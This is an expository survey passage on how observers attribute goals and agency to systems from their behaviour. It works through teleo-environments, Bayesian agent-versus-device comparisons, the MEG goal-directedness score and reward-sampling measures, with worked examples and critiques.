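In each step, the agent and its environment produce their outputs at the same time, and each then receives the other's output. The policy never receives the success signal, so the agent may not know whether it has succeeded.

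Let V(π, ε) be the probability that success occurs at least once when the policy π runs in the teleo-environment ε. Since there can be only one first success,

V(π, ε) = Σ Pr(the first success comes at step n), with the sum over all steps n.

The policy π is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher V. "Nothing" means that success has not come at this step, not that the agent has failed, and only the first success counts.

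If π is optimal for ε, the theorist may say that the system acts like a perfectly rational agent that believes its surroundings behave like ε and wants the success signal. McGregor and colleagues call ε a permissible attribution. ε does not have to match the system's real surroundings. For example, if the robot that always steps right is in a corridor with no charger, the theorist may still attribute to it the belief that there is a charger on the right.

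A teleo-environment therefore combines belief and goal. This makes sense because, as McGregor and colleagues point out, an observer can infer preferences from behaviour only if they know the beliefs, and vice versa. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home, for example, may expect a dry day or may enjoy getting wet. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually avoid this problem by treating the environment as known. Those who work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, tend to look for a single belief state tied to the system's actual environment. McGregor and colleagues leave out the true environment and consider every attribution that fits the behaviour.

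### A goal for every deterministic policy

Every policy has at least one permissible attribution. If success never comes whatever the agent does, all policies score 0 and all are optimal. All policies are also optimal if success is certain at the first step. A device that flips a fair coin forever can therefore be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes its actions make no difference. This attribution is compatible with any behaviour, so it doesn't explain why the device behaves as it does.

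A more demanding test is whether some teleo-environment has π as its only optimal policy. In that case, anyone who knew the goal and the beliefs could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues say that such a teleo-environment specifies the policy, and they prove a simple result:

A policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

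To see why a policy that is uniquely optimal must be deterministic, suppose that after some history π chooses at random, going left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. Make two copies of π that differ from it only at that point, where one copy always goes left and the other always goes right. Running π is the same as running the left copy with probability 0.3 and the right copy with probability 0.7, so

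V(π, ε) = 0.3 · V(left copy, ε) + 0.7 · V(right copy, ε).

An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. If π is optimal, neither copy can score higher than π, so both must score the same as π. Both copies are then optimal too, and π is not the only optimal policy.

In the other direction, any deterministic policy π is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. McGregor and colleagues describe one in which the system must act exactly as π does or immediately and permanently lose all chance of success. For example, the readings can be random, with every reading possible at every step, and success can have probability 1/2 at each step as long as all earlier actions matched π, and probability 0 after the first deviation. Since π never deviates, it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A policy that copies π for two steps and deviates at the third has three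 chances, because the success signal comes at the same moment as the action, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. Any other policy deviates with positive probability after some possible history, before success has become certain, so it also succeeds with probability less than 1.

This construction assigns a goal to every deterministic machine described so far. The Odd NOT Channel had no evident purpose, but it is the only rational behaviour for an agent that believes it can succeed only by copying and flipping bits in exactly that pattern. (Under McGregor and colleagues' convention, the channel's outputs come one step later.) The latch, the clock and the wheel that only turns right can be assigned goals in the same way.

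A random policy can also have a nontrivial attribution. The All-is-Golden Channel never outputs two 0s in a row, so the theorist may suppose that two 0s in a row would end any chance of success and that nothing else matters. The channel is optimal for that teleo-environment, but so is every other policy that avoids two 0s in a row. The attributed goal therefore explains why the pair never occurs, but not how often the channel outputs 0 when a 0 is safe.

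McGregor and colleagues call the theorem, "in a sense", a no-go result, though they admit that it is not mathematically surprising. The behaviours that a goal can specify are exactly the deterministic ones. An observer can recognise these without thinking about goals, so there is no further feature of agents' behaviour to test for. The theorem's force depends on allowing the theorist to attribute any goal and any beliefs, however contrived, and anyone who wants to distinguish agents from other things will have to restrict that choice.

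The attributions also vary more than they do in classical decision theory. A decision theorist starts from a person's preferences among gambles or acts, and can often represent them by probabilities and utilities that are unique except for simple changes, such as a change of scale. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, and find that teleo-environments that specify the same policy can be "of very different character".

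### Acting as though success has not come

The beliefs and goals attributed to a system should change sensibly as it acts and receives readings. Otherwise, they describe it only at a single moment. The standard rule for this is Bayesian filtering, in which the agent updates its probabilities for the state of the world after each observation. McGregor and colleagues show that attributed beliefs can follow a similar rule that differs in one respect.

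Suppose that π is optimal for ε, and that the system takes action a and receives reading s without succeeding at that step. Let π′ be the remaining policy, and let ε′ be the teleo-environment conditioned on these events. Then π′ is optimal for ε′. If another policy did better in ε′, switching from π to that policy only after a and s would raise the total probability of success, because there is some chance of reaching that point without having succeeded. This contradicts the assumption that π is optimal.

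The update is peculiar because it assumes the system has not yet succeeded, although the system receives no success signal and may have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because what the agent wants affects how its attributed beliefs change. They illustrate it with two environments, X and Y. At the first step, the agent succeeds and enters X with probability 0.9. Otherwise it enters Y without succeeding. In X it would need action A to succeed a second time, and in Y it needs action B to succeed at all. The agent cannot tell X from Y using its sensors.

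An outsider who sees only the readings and actions will put the probability of X at 0.9. An agent that reasoned this way and then tried to succeed from that point on would choose A. Assume for simplicity that the right action always works. If the agent chooses A, it succeeds at least once with probability 0.9, because A is redundant in X, where it has already succeeded, and wrong in Y. Choosing B raises that probability to 1, because B is right in Y. To succeed at least once, the agent should therefore choose B however likely X is, as long as Y is possible. Similarly, someone who can't remember whether they posted an important form may send another copy, since the second copy matters only if they never sent the first.

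Under value-laden filtering, this agent is certain that it is in Y. The theorist can get the same behaviour with ordinary Bayesian filtering by changing the original attribution so that the agent can succeed only once. McGregor and colleagues call this change single-success truncation and prove that it doesn't alter any policy's chance of success. In the changed version, action A no longer achieves anything in X, so an agent that is 90% sure it is in X still chooses B. Even a theorist who insists that attributed beliefs update consistently therefore cannot tell from the choice of B whether the agent is certain that it is in Y or 90% sure that it is in X.

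### When memory is limited

Real systems can't carry out every policy, so comparing them with all possible policies may be unfair. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask whether a policy is optimal within a restricted class, such as the policies that a machine with n memory states can produce. If splicing two members of the class always gives another member, the argument about updating still works. It can fail when memory is limited, because a machine that switches policies after a particular history must remember whether that history occurred.

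The absent-minded driver, a classic problem in decision theory, shows what can happen. A driver is going home at night along a road with two exits. The first leads nowhere useful, the second leads home, and anyone who passes both has missed the way. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by. All the driver can do is choose a probability q of turning off and use it at both exits. The chance of getting home is

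(1 − q) · q,

since the driver has to pass the first exit and take the second. Always turning off gives 0, and so does never turning off. The best choice is q = 1/2, which gives 1/4.

Tossing a coin is therefore uniquely optimal among policies without memory, although no random policy can be uniquely optimal among all policies. That theorem still holds for any restricted class that contains every deterministic policy. The attributed beliefs also fail to update properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated problem is to turn off at the next one. This driver tosses the coin again and succeeds half the time, whereas a driver with q = 0.9 would succeed nine times out of ten. The best available policy at the start of the road is therefore no longer the best for the updated problem.

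Random choice does not cause the trouble. In another of McGregor and colleagues' examples, a machine has to give a starting signal once and then keep repeating whichever reading it last received. There are two possible readings, and the machine's two memory states would be enough to repeat them perfectly if it never had to start. But one state has to produce the starting signal, so the best the machine can do is repeat one reading correctly and answer the other with the starting signal. This gives it one even chance of success and no chance after that. Once the machine has started, a policy that used both states almost entirely for repeating would do better. A third memory state would remove the conflict.

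An observer who has only the behaviour cannot distinguish the driver from a device built to toss coins, because the driver's policy has one causal state and the device has the same ε-transducer. The minimal model shows how much memory the behaviour uses, but not how much the system had available. Tossing a coin is a clever way to get home if the driver had no memory to use, but a poor one if the driver could have remembered the first exit. In the second case, the theorist should look for a different goal.

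### Which attributions are worth making

The attribution in which any deviation from the policy makes success impossible has the same problem as Dennett's lectern example. The theorist has to know the whole policy before writing the attribution down, so it predicts nothing that the policy did not already predict. Dennett would reject it for that reason. McGregor and colleagues agree that it will rarely, if ever, be useful for explaining a real agent, but their framework gives no grounds for preferring another attribution. They call such grounds a crucial missing component. Dennett holds that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, whereas the framework only separates attributions that are consistent with a policy from those that are not.

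Requiring exact optimality can exclude even the attribution that people would naturally make. "It wants to win and knows the rules" predicts most moves of a strong chess program that occasionally blunders. This attribution is not permissible because the program doesn't play optimally, whereas one that simply lists all of its moves is permissible if the program is deterministic. To keep the natural attribution, the theorist would have to invent beliefs under which the blunders are optimal, or compare the program only with others that have the same limits. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the missing criterion involves such limits, but they have only begun to study them. Other researchers rank attributions by simplicity or calculate the posterior odds that a system is an agent, and both methods require assumptions beyond the behaviour itself.

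An attribution in this framework also leaves out how the agent thinks. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, even though both beliefs describe the same jar. A teleo-environment cannot distinguish these beliefs because it contains only what would happen. Similarly, "it wants to reach the right-hand end" and "it wants to get as far as possible from the left-hand end" give the corridor robot the same readings and successes, and so the same teleo-environment. McGregor and colleagues note that such differences in form seem important for explaining an agent's delays and errors. An exact input-output model with discrete steps includes the errors, but it includes delays only if someone has chosen the steps and symbols to record them.

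### Reading beliefs into internal states

Some as-if work attaches beliefs to a system's internal states instead of to its behaviour as a whole. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) use what they call an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the states of something outside the system that the system can only partly observe. When an input moves the system from one internal state to another, the new state's distribution must be the one obtained by updating the old state's distribution on that input using Bayes' rule.

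The counter in the maze with unreliable cues, which stores the lead n of left cues over right cues, is a good candidate. The map can assign to each n the planner's belief, which gives odds of 9ⁿ to 1 that the reward is on the left. A left cue moves the counter from n to n + 1. By Bayes' rule, it also multiplies the odds by 9, giving 9ⁿ⁺¹ to 1, the belief that the map assigns to n + 1. A right cue lowers the counter by 1 and divides the odds by 9. The observer can therefore treat the mechanical counter as a belief that updates by Bayes' rule.

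But the same counter has other consistent interpretations. If the observer assumes that cues are correct three times out of four instead of nine times out of ten, a left cue multiplies the odds by 3, and odds of 3ⁿ to 1 work equally well. If the observer assumes that the cues are unrelated to the reward, every position of the counter can stand for the same belief. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for a consistent interpretation as relatively weak in formal terms, and note that interpretations are not unique when they exist. The counter already has the states of the minimal model, so minimising it would not remove any of these interpretations.

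Adding a goal narrows the choice of interpretation a little. McGregor and colleagues report that Biehl and Virgo extended interpretation maps in 2022 to systems that act. Given the attributed beliefs, the system's actions must now be the best way to gain a reward that counts for less the later it comes. The robot in the maze steers towards the side with more cues, which makes sense if it wants the reward and trusts the cues. It makes equal sense if the robot believes that the cues are wrong nine times out of ten and wants to avoid whatever is in the maze. The robot's behaviour is also consistent with the interpretation on which the cues mean nothing, since a robot that has learned nothing about the two sides may choose either.

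In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates their theorem as saying that the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, meaning a copy that may merge some of the system's states but otherwise keeps its structure. The original theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that everything is deterministic. Few animals or robots meet those conditions, and researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks without any apparent model.

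*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers such systems. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensory input. The theorem holds whether the agent regulates its surroundings or its own internal state, and in both cases the beliefs are about the environment. It applies much more widely than Conant and Ashby's, but it concludes only that an observer can interpret the agent this way, so the model need not be an identifiable part inside the agent.

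The observer also has to specify the task before using the theorem to attribute any beliefs, so the goal is an assumption. A thermostat wired backwards, which turns the heater on when the room is hot and off when it is cold, fails to regulate an ordinary house. It would regulate the temperature well in a house where the "heater" cooled the air, and an observer who assumed such a house could interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about it.

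## Bayesian comparison of goals and rules

An observer can attribute a goal even to a thermostat wired backwards by inventing a house where the "heater" cools the air. Predictions made in advance give the observer a way to reject such contrived goals. Before watching a system, the observer writes down how it would probably behave if it pursued one of several goals, and if it followed one of several rules. The actual behaviour then supports whichever description made it more probable. Bayes' rule converts this comparison into a probability that the system is an agent.

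Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) worked out such a comparison in full in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs and past outputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the function it optimises. They expect the better description to depend on the system. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a thrown stone, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain. For a thermostat, "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The network is purely reactive, so in this scheme a system can count as an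 agent without any memory.

### Two ways to predict the same outputs

The observer begins with a set of devices and gives each device d a weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1. For inputs x, each device assigns some probability to the outputs y. The device mixture is the weighted average:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), with the sum over all devices d.

A device that predicted the outputs well raises this average, but only in proportion to the weight it had beforehand.

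The agent mixture is harder to build, and Orseau and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to do it. The observer assumes an environment, or a set of possible environments that the agent learns about. For each utility function u on a list, the observer works out the best actions at every step. Since real agents make mistakes, the model agent is ε-greedy, meaning it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so it starts with a uniform prior over values between 0 and 1.

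Averaging over ε gives a simple formula. Suppose that there are A possible actions, that exactly one of them is best at each step, and that the system took the best one at k of T steps. Then

π_u(y | x) = (1/(A − 1))^(T − k) · 1/((T + 1) · C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The agent mixture M_g is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the utility functions. If the observer thinks beforehand that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

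P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The same rule gives a probability for each goal on the list, so one calculation addresses both whether the system has a goal and which goal it is.

### Ten steps to the right

In the experiments, the system is a triangle that can move in four directions on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Reaching each balloon is a possible goal with weight 1/4. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along a passage, each step is the only best move for reaching the red balloon, and the other balloons lie elsewhere. With T = k = 10, the formula gives 1/11 for the red goal, so the agent mixture is at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. The other three goals add a negligible amount.

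A device on this grid chooses its action from a context, which consists of its last action and the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four colours). With 24 contexts and four actions, there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Devices may also act at random, so each context has its own probabilities for the four actions, and the observer starts out treating all such probabilities as equally likely. The average comes to

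M_d(y | x) = Π (A − 1)! · (T_c1! · … · T_cA!) / (T_c + A − 1)!,

with the product over all contexts c, where T_c is the number of steps in context c and T_ci is the number of those steps on which the system took action i. If the triangle was already moving right and the cells ahead were empty, all ten steps share one context. The device mixture is then 3! · 10!/13! = 1/286, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is

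(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

After n steps to the right, the model of an agent that wants the red balloon gives another step right a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), while the device model gives it (n + 1)/(n + 4). After ten steps, these are 11/12 and 11/14. The device model's probability is lower because it starts with four equally likely actions, whereas the goal already singles out one. Each step right adds to the agent model's advantage, so after 100 steps the probability that the system is an agent would be about 0.998. A wheel that could only roll right would get the same probability if it rolled along the same passage.

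A corner in the passage makes the agent description even more probable. Suppose the triangle takes five steps right, meets a wall, turns up, and takes four more steps up, and that this is the only shortest path to the balloon. The agent mixture is still about 1/44, but the device mixture now needs three contexts and falls to 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35 = 1/7,840. The probability of an agent therefore rises to about 0.994.

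The result for the straight passage also depends on how many goals the observer lists. With N equally weighted goals, if the others still add almost nothing, the agent mixture is about 1/(11N). This equals 1/286 when N is 26, and the comparison favours the device description when N is larger. An observer who lists 30 balloons instead of four gets a probability of about 0.46 for the agent description from the same ten steps.

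### The paths that Orseau and colleagues tried

The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves, so the results could not be checked against any fact about what the triangle wanted. The experiments test whether the results agree with intuition. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower numbers mean better predictions. A difference of 1 means the path was about 2.7 times as probable under one description as under the other.

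| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in a circle for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |
| Changing goal on the way, if agents may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
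| The same path, if agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |

The figures for turning at walls are inconsistent. The two likelihoods differ by 25.46, but the value given for the agent's posterior implies a difference of 17.24. Even the smaller difference favours the device by about 30 million to one, so the verdict stands. (For the circle, the device formula gives 18.08, so 18.01 may be a misprint.)

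The slow route shows that an agent can be inefficient. The triangle takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs, yet the agent description leads by more than on the straight route, 11.49 against 6.85. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The better description's lead can also grow over more steps on a longer path.

For the random path, the probability of a device is 0.92, but this is a poor guide to what the triangle is doing. Assuming that all four directions are equally likely at every step gives a score of 100 · ln 4 ≈ 138.63, which is better than both mixtures. The posterior only divides probability between the two descriptions the observer supplied, even when both fit badly.

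Allowing agents to change goals reverses the result. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns to another before reaching it. If each agent must keep a single goal, much of this path looks like mistakes, and the comparison favours the device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore added agents that may switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. With these included, the comparison favours the agent description by 34.18. The idea came from psychologists who had noticed that people often change goals in the middle of a route.

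The two mixtures also use different information. The observer works out an agent's best moves from its position on a map, but a device may use only its last action and the cell ahead. "Move towards the strongest smell" is as much a rule as "turn when you meet a wall". If the magenta balloon had a smell, a device that could detect it could go straight to the balloon, but the device mixture contains no such device. The fact that the straight route favours the agent mixture may therefore be partly evidence that the triangle responds to something the devices in the mixture cannot detect.

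### What the probability is about

The probability of 0.87 that the triangle is an agent reflects how well two sets of models, both chosen by the observer, predicted its ten steps. A planner, a lookup table and a trained network that produced the same steps would all get 0.87. Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system can be described in terms of either goals or rules, and they call their probability subjective because it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. It therefore differs from a probability of 0.87 that a mushroom is poisonous, which concerns a fact that a laboratory could settle.

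McGregor and colleagues see their theorem about deterministic policies as a challenge to the Bayesian method. If every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and some beliefs, then for any deterministic device, a broad enough list of agents includes one that behaves in exactly the same way, so no deterministic behaviour could rule out every agent on the list.

The best reply is that Bayes' rule counts the cost of a generous list. Imagine an observer who includes a goal for every possible sequence of ten moves, each satisfied only by making exactly those moves. There are 4¹⁰ such goals, just over a million, and each has a weight of 1/4¹⁰. One of them fits the ten steps to the right perfectly, but its weight is tiny. Many others fit some of the steps. The number of goals that agree with the path at exactly k steps is C(10, k) · 3^(10 − k), so together they contribute

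(1/4¹⁰) · C(10, k) · 3^(10 − k) · (1/3)^(10 − k) · 1/(11 · C(10, k)) = (1/4¹⁰) · 1/11.

There are eleven possible values of k, from 0 to 10, so the mixture comes to 1/4¹⁰. Random guessing would give the same value, and the value would be the same for any other path. An observer who treats every goal as equally likely therefore makes no prediction, and the probability of an agent drops to about 0.0003.

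The theorem concerns whether some goal fits a behaviour after the fact, while the Bayesian method tests whether a list of goals written beforehand would have predicted it. The posterior ranks the possible attributions, which McGregor and colleagues do not do, but the ranking comes from the weights given to the goals. The same ten steps give a posterior of 0.87 with four goals, 0.46 with thirty and 0.0003 with a million, and the triangle's behaviour does not determine which list to use. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving more weight to goals and devices with shorter descriptions, but the observer must then choose the language in which to describe them.

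*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a more general argument about choices like these. It argues that agency depends on a frame of reference and is not an invariant, measurable property of an input-output system. On its account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and steer its experience in light of them. Whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on commitments that an observer makes independently. Orseau and colleagues avoid one such commitment by assuming a clearly identified system. Their method usefully makes the others explicit, so two observers who disagree about the triangle can identify the weight on which they differ.

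### How goal-directed a policy is

Some researchers prefer to score goal-directedness rather than choose between two labels. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Following Dennett, they measure how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour.

The measure needs a model of how a system would behave if it pursued a utility function U with more or less skill. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single decision, the resulting policy chooses action a in situation s with probability

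π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | b, s]), with the sum over all actions b.

The number β represents skill. At 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. Unlike an ε-greedy agent, this agent makes a mistake less often the more expected utility the mistake loses. For decisions over many steps, the expected utility of an action also accounts for later consequences and later mistakes.

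The score is how much better the best-fitting π_β predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A) ) ], with the sum over all decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right equally often and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 2 and goes towards the cheese with the same probability, 0.8. It predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

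Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score, because β adjusts. A completely random policy scores 0. Any policy whose actions can't affect the utility also scores 0, so the observer can't attribute to a mouse a desire for sunshine tomorrow. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times out of five also scores 0.19, since β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because that mouse's failure is no more likely to be an accident than the other mouse's success, and they mention that its score could be made negative instead.

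MEG differs from Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian posterior mainly in comparing goals with random guessing instead of rules. For the triangle's ten steps to the right, the negative log likelihoods are 13.86 for guessing among four directions, 5.66 for the device mixture and 3.78 for the agent mixture. The device mixture, which does not refer to goals, therefore achieves most of the agent mixture's improvement over guessing. If ten steps right is the only best policy for reaching the balloon, the triangle and the wheel both get the maximum MEG of 13.86. A high score means that a goal predicts the behaviour well, but a simple rule may predict it just as well.

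The second difference is that MEG takes the best-fitting skill level, and the best-fitting utility when the observer doesn't know it, whereas the Bayesian method averages over the possibilities. Because MEG takes the maximum, it doesn't penalise a longer list of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, as a result, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the set of utilities is rich enough. For example, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us little.

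To avoid this, they let the observer define utilities over something other than the actions, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese. The observer must then know how actions affect these things and be able to run other policies in the environment. An ε-transducer does not contain that information, so nobody can calculate this version of MEG from an input-output model of the system alone.

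### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing it one square further up than its move would take it. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

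One experiment compared ε-greedy policies of decreasing quality, with ε at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their scores for the environment's own reward were 2.4, 0.20 and 0.001. A small neural network was also trained to find the utility over squares that best predicted the policy, which gave scores of 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large. One likely reason is that the model of a skilled agent predicts that it will avoid costly mistakes, but an ε-greedy policy is as likely to step onto the cliff as to make any other mistake.

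In another experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an easier goal provides less evidence that an agent is deliberately pursuing it, because more policies do well on it. The last row does not quite fit this pattern, since the score for the actual reward rises again from 16.8 to 18.9. The score for the best utility stays high throughout. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does.

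This result is a problem for identifying the system's goal, because the policy was optimal for a reward covering four squares, but the measure gives a higher score to a narrower goal that the designers did not set. In the first row, the best utility found scores lower than the actual reward, even though the actual reward is itself a utility over squares. The network's search can get stuck, so its scores are only lower bounds.

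MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects a target only through intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The corridor robot can reach its charger only by changing its position, so it is at least as goal-directed towards positions as towards being charged. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage because an observer need not look far into the future to find signs of a goal. But it also means that a high score doesn't distinguish the robot's ultimate goal from its means of achieving it.

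### Objections to scoring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. Some of their examples concern goals that a system cannot affect. If the grid contains no cheese, all behaviour gets the same score for wanting cheese, including behaviour we would call searching. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse whose goal is to collect black holes behaves no differently from one that wanders. MEG is 0 if every choice leads to the same utility, which seems right for a measure of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

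Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or the cheese now but not tomorrow. In a grid that only contains one piece of cheese, utilities for the first three goals give the same score. The observer could tell them apart by putting other food in the grid, but each new grid raises further distinctions.

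Rajcic and Søgaard also object to the assumption of a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and on what the other expects. Known methods for solving such problems quickly become computationally impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

They conclude, correctly, that a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. But the scores are less arbitrary than the paper's title suggests, because two observers who agree on the environment, the variables and the utilities to consider will get the same score of 0.19 for the mouse.

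Another objection is that some agents vary their behaviour on purpose. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to identify agency. One of its examples is an artificial agent that tries to visit the widest possible range of states and actions. Such agents can perform as well as reward-maximising agents, but their behaviour is far more diverse. Under an ε-greedy model with a single target, much of this variety would count as error, and the agent's MEG score would probably be low unless the observer considered variety a possible goal.

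The same paper points out that the best poker player can lose because of bad luck. This is not much of a problem for either method, because both score the player's decisions, not the result. Lack of ability is more of a problem, because a weak player who badly wants to win makes many poor decisions and may look indifferent. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 for language models. It measures what a model can do in controlled environments, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and then checks how close the model comes to it on a task. A weak player who uses all of a limited ability would score well. The method needs separate tests of ability and has to assume that the system tries its best in them.

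### Policies that suit many rewards

MEG searches for the utility that best predicts a given policy. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead count how often a policy results from optimising randomly chosen rewards. They compare three ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy uniformly at random. The second picks a random reward for every state or transition, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards. The third does the same but gives almost all states or transitions a reward near zero, so the policy has to aim for a few distant places. Xu and Rivera use these sparse rewards as a stand-in for simple goals.

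The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio of two probabilities, for example

G(π) = Pr(π | optimise a random reward) / Pr(π | pick a policy at random).

For example, a robot in a world with two rooms can either stay where it is or move to the other room. It has four deterministic policies, each with probability 1/4 if one is picked at random. If each room has a random reward that the robot collects whenever it arrives or stays there, the optimal policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Either room is equally likely to be better, so "go left and stay" and "go right and stay" each have probability 1/2, and G is 2 for both. "Stay wherever you are" and "keep changing rooms" are optimal only if the rewards are exactly tied, so G is 0 for both.

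As with the list of balloons, the result depends on which rewards the observer allows. If rewards were attached to moves instead of rooms, a robot could earn rewards by changing rooms forever, and that policy would no longer score 0. The alternative to a goal is again random behaviour, which Xu and Rivera model with uniformly random policies. They say these only roughly approximate Orseau and colleagues' mixture of devices, and they find the mixture more elegant.

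Larger worlds have too many possible rewards to check each one, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier. They produce half of the policies by optimising a reward and half by the other method, and the classifier estimates the probability p that a given policy came from optimising a reward. Bayes' rule then gives G = p/(1 − p). They generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions, and gave the classifier various features of each policy. The most useful feature was how often the policy stays in the same state, which optimal policies did less. The next most useful was how many other states the policy can reach directly from the states it visits, which was higher for optimal policies. A neural network did hardly better than logistic regression. With these features, the classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones.

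The two-room robot shows how such features can mislead. "Keep changing rooms" never stays put, so a classifier that relied on how rarely a policy stays put would rate it highest, although its true score is 0. Something similar may have happened when Xu and Rivera used Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They altered policies trained for the task to stay put less often, and were surprised that the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. In another test, they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The scores should have fallen, but they stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

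Xu and Rivera also tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others with feedback on only one or ten random tokens per text, by analogy with ordinary and sparse rewards. A classifier then used each model's internal activity to estimate which kind of feedback it had received. On models trained on a different set of maths problems, the classifier put the three kinds in the right order. It had therefore detected something about how the models were trained, but Xu and Rivera did not show that a model with sparser feedback pursues goals any more than the others do.

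Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that classifiers can find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. This does not contradict the LLaMA result, because Xu and Rivera's classifier used a network's activity rather than its weights, and sorting points into two groups is a very minimal kind of goal. In both experiments, the classifier had access to the system's internals.

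## Changing what actions do, as a test for goals

A triangle moving right along a passage towards a balloon behaves like a wheel that can only roll right, as long as the balloon stays where it is. If someone moved the balloon to the other end, a triangle that wanted it would turn round once it learned of the move, but the wheel would keep rolling right. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

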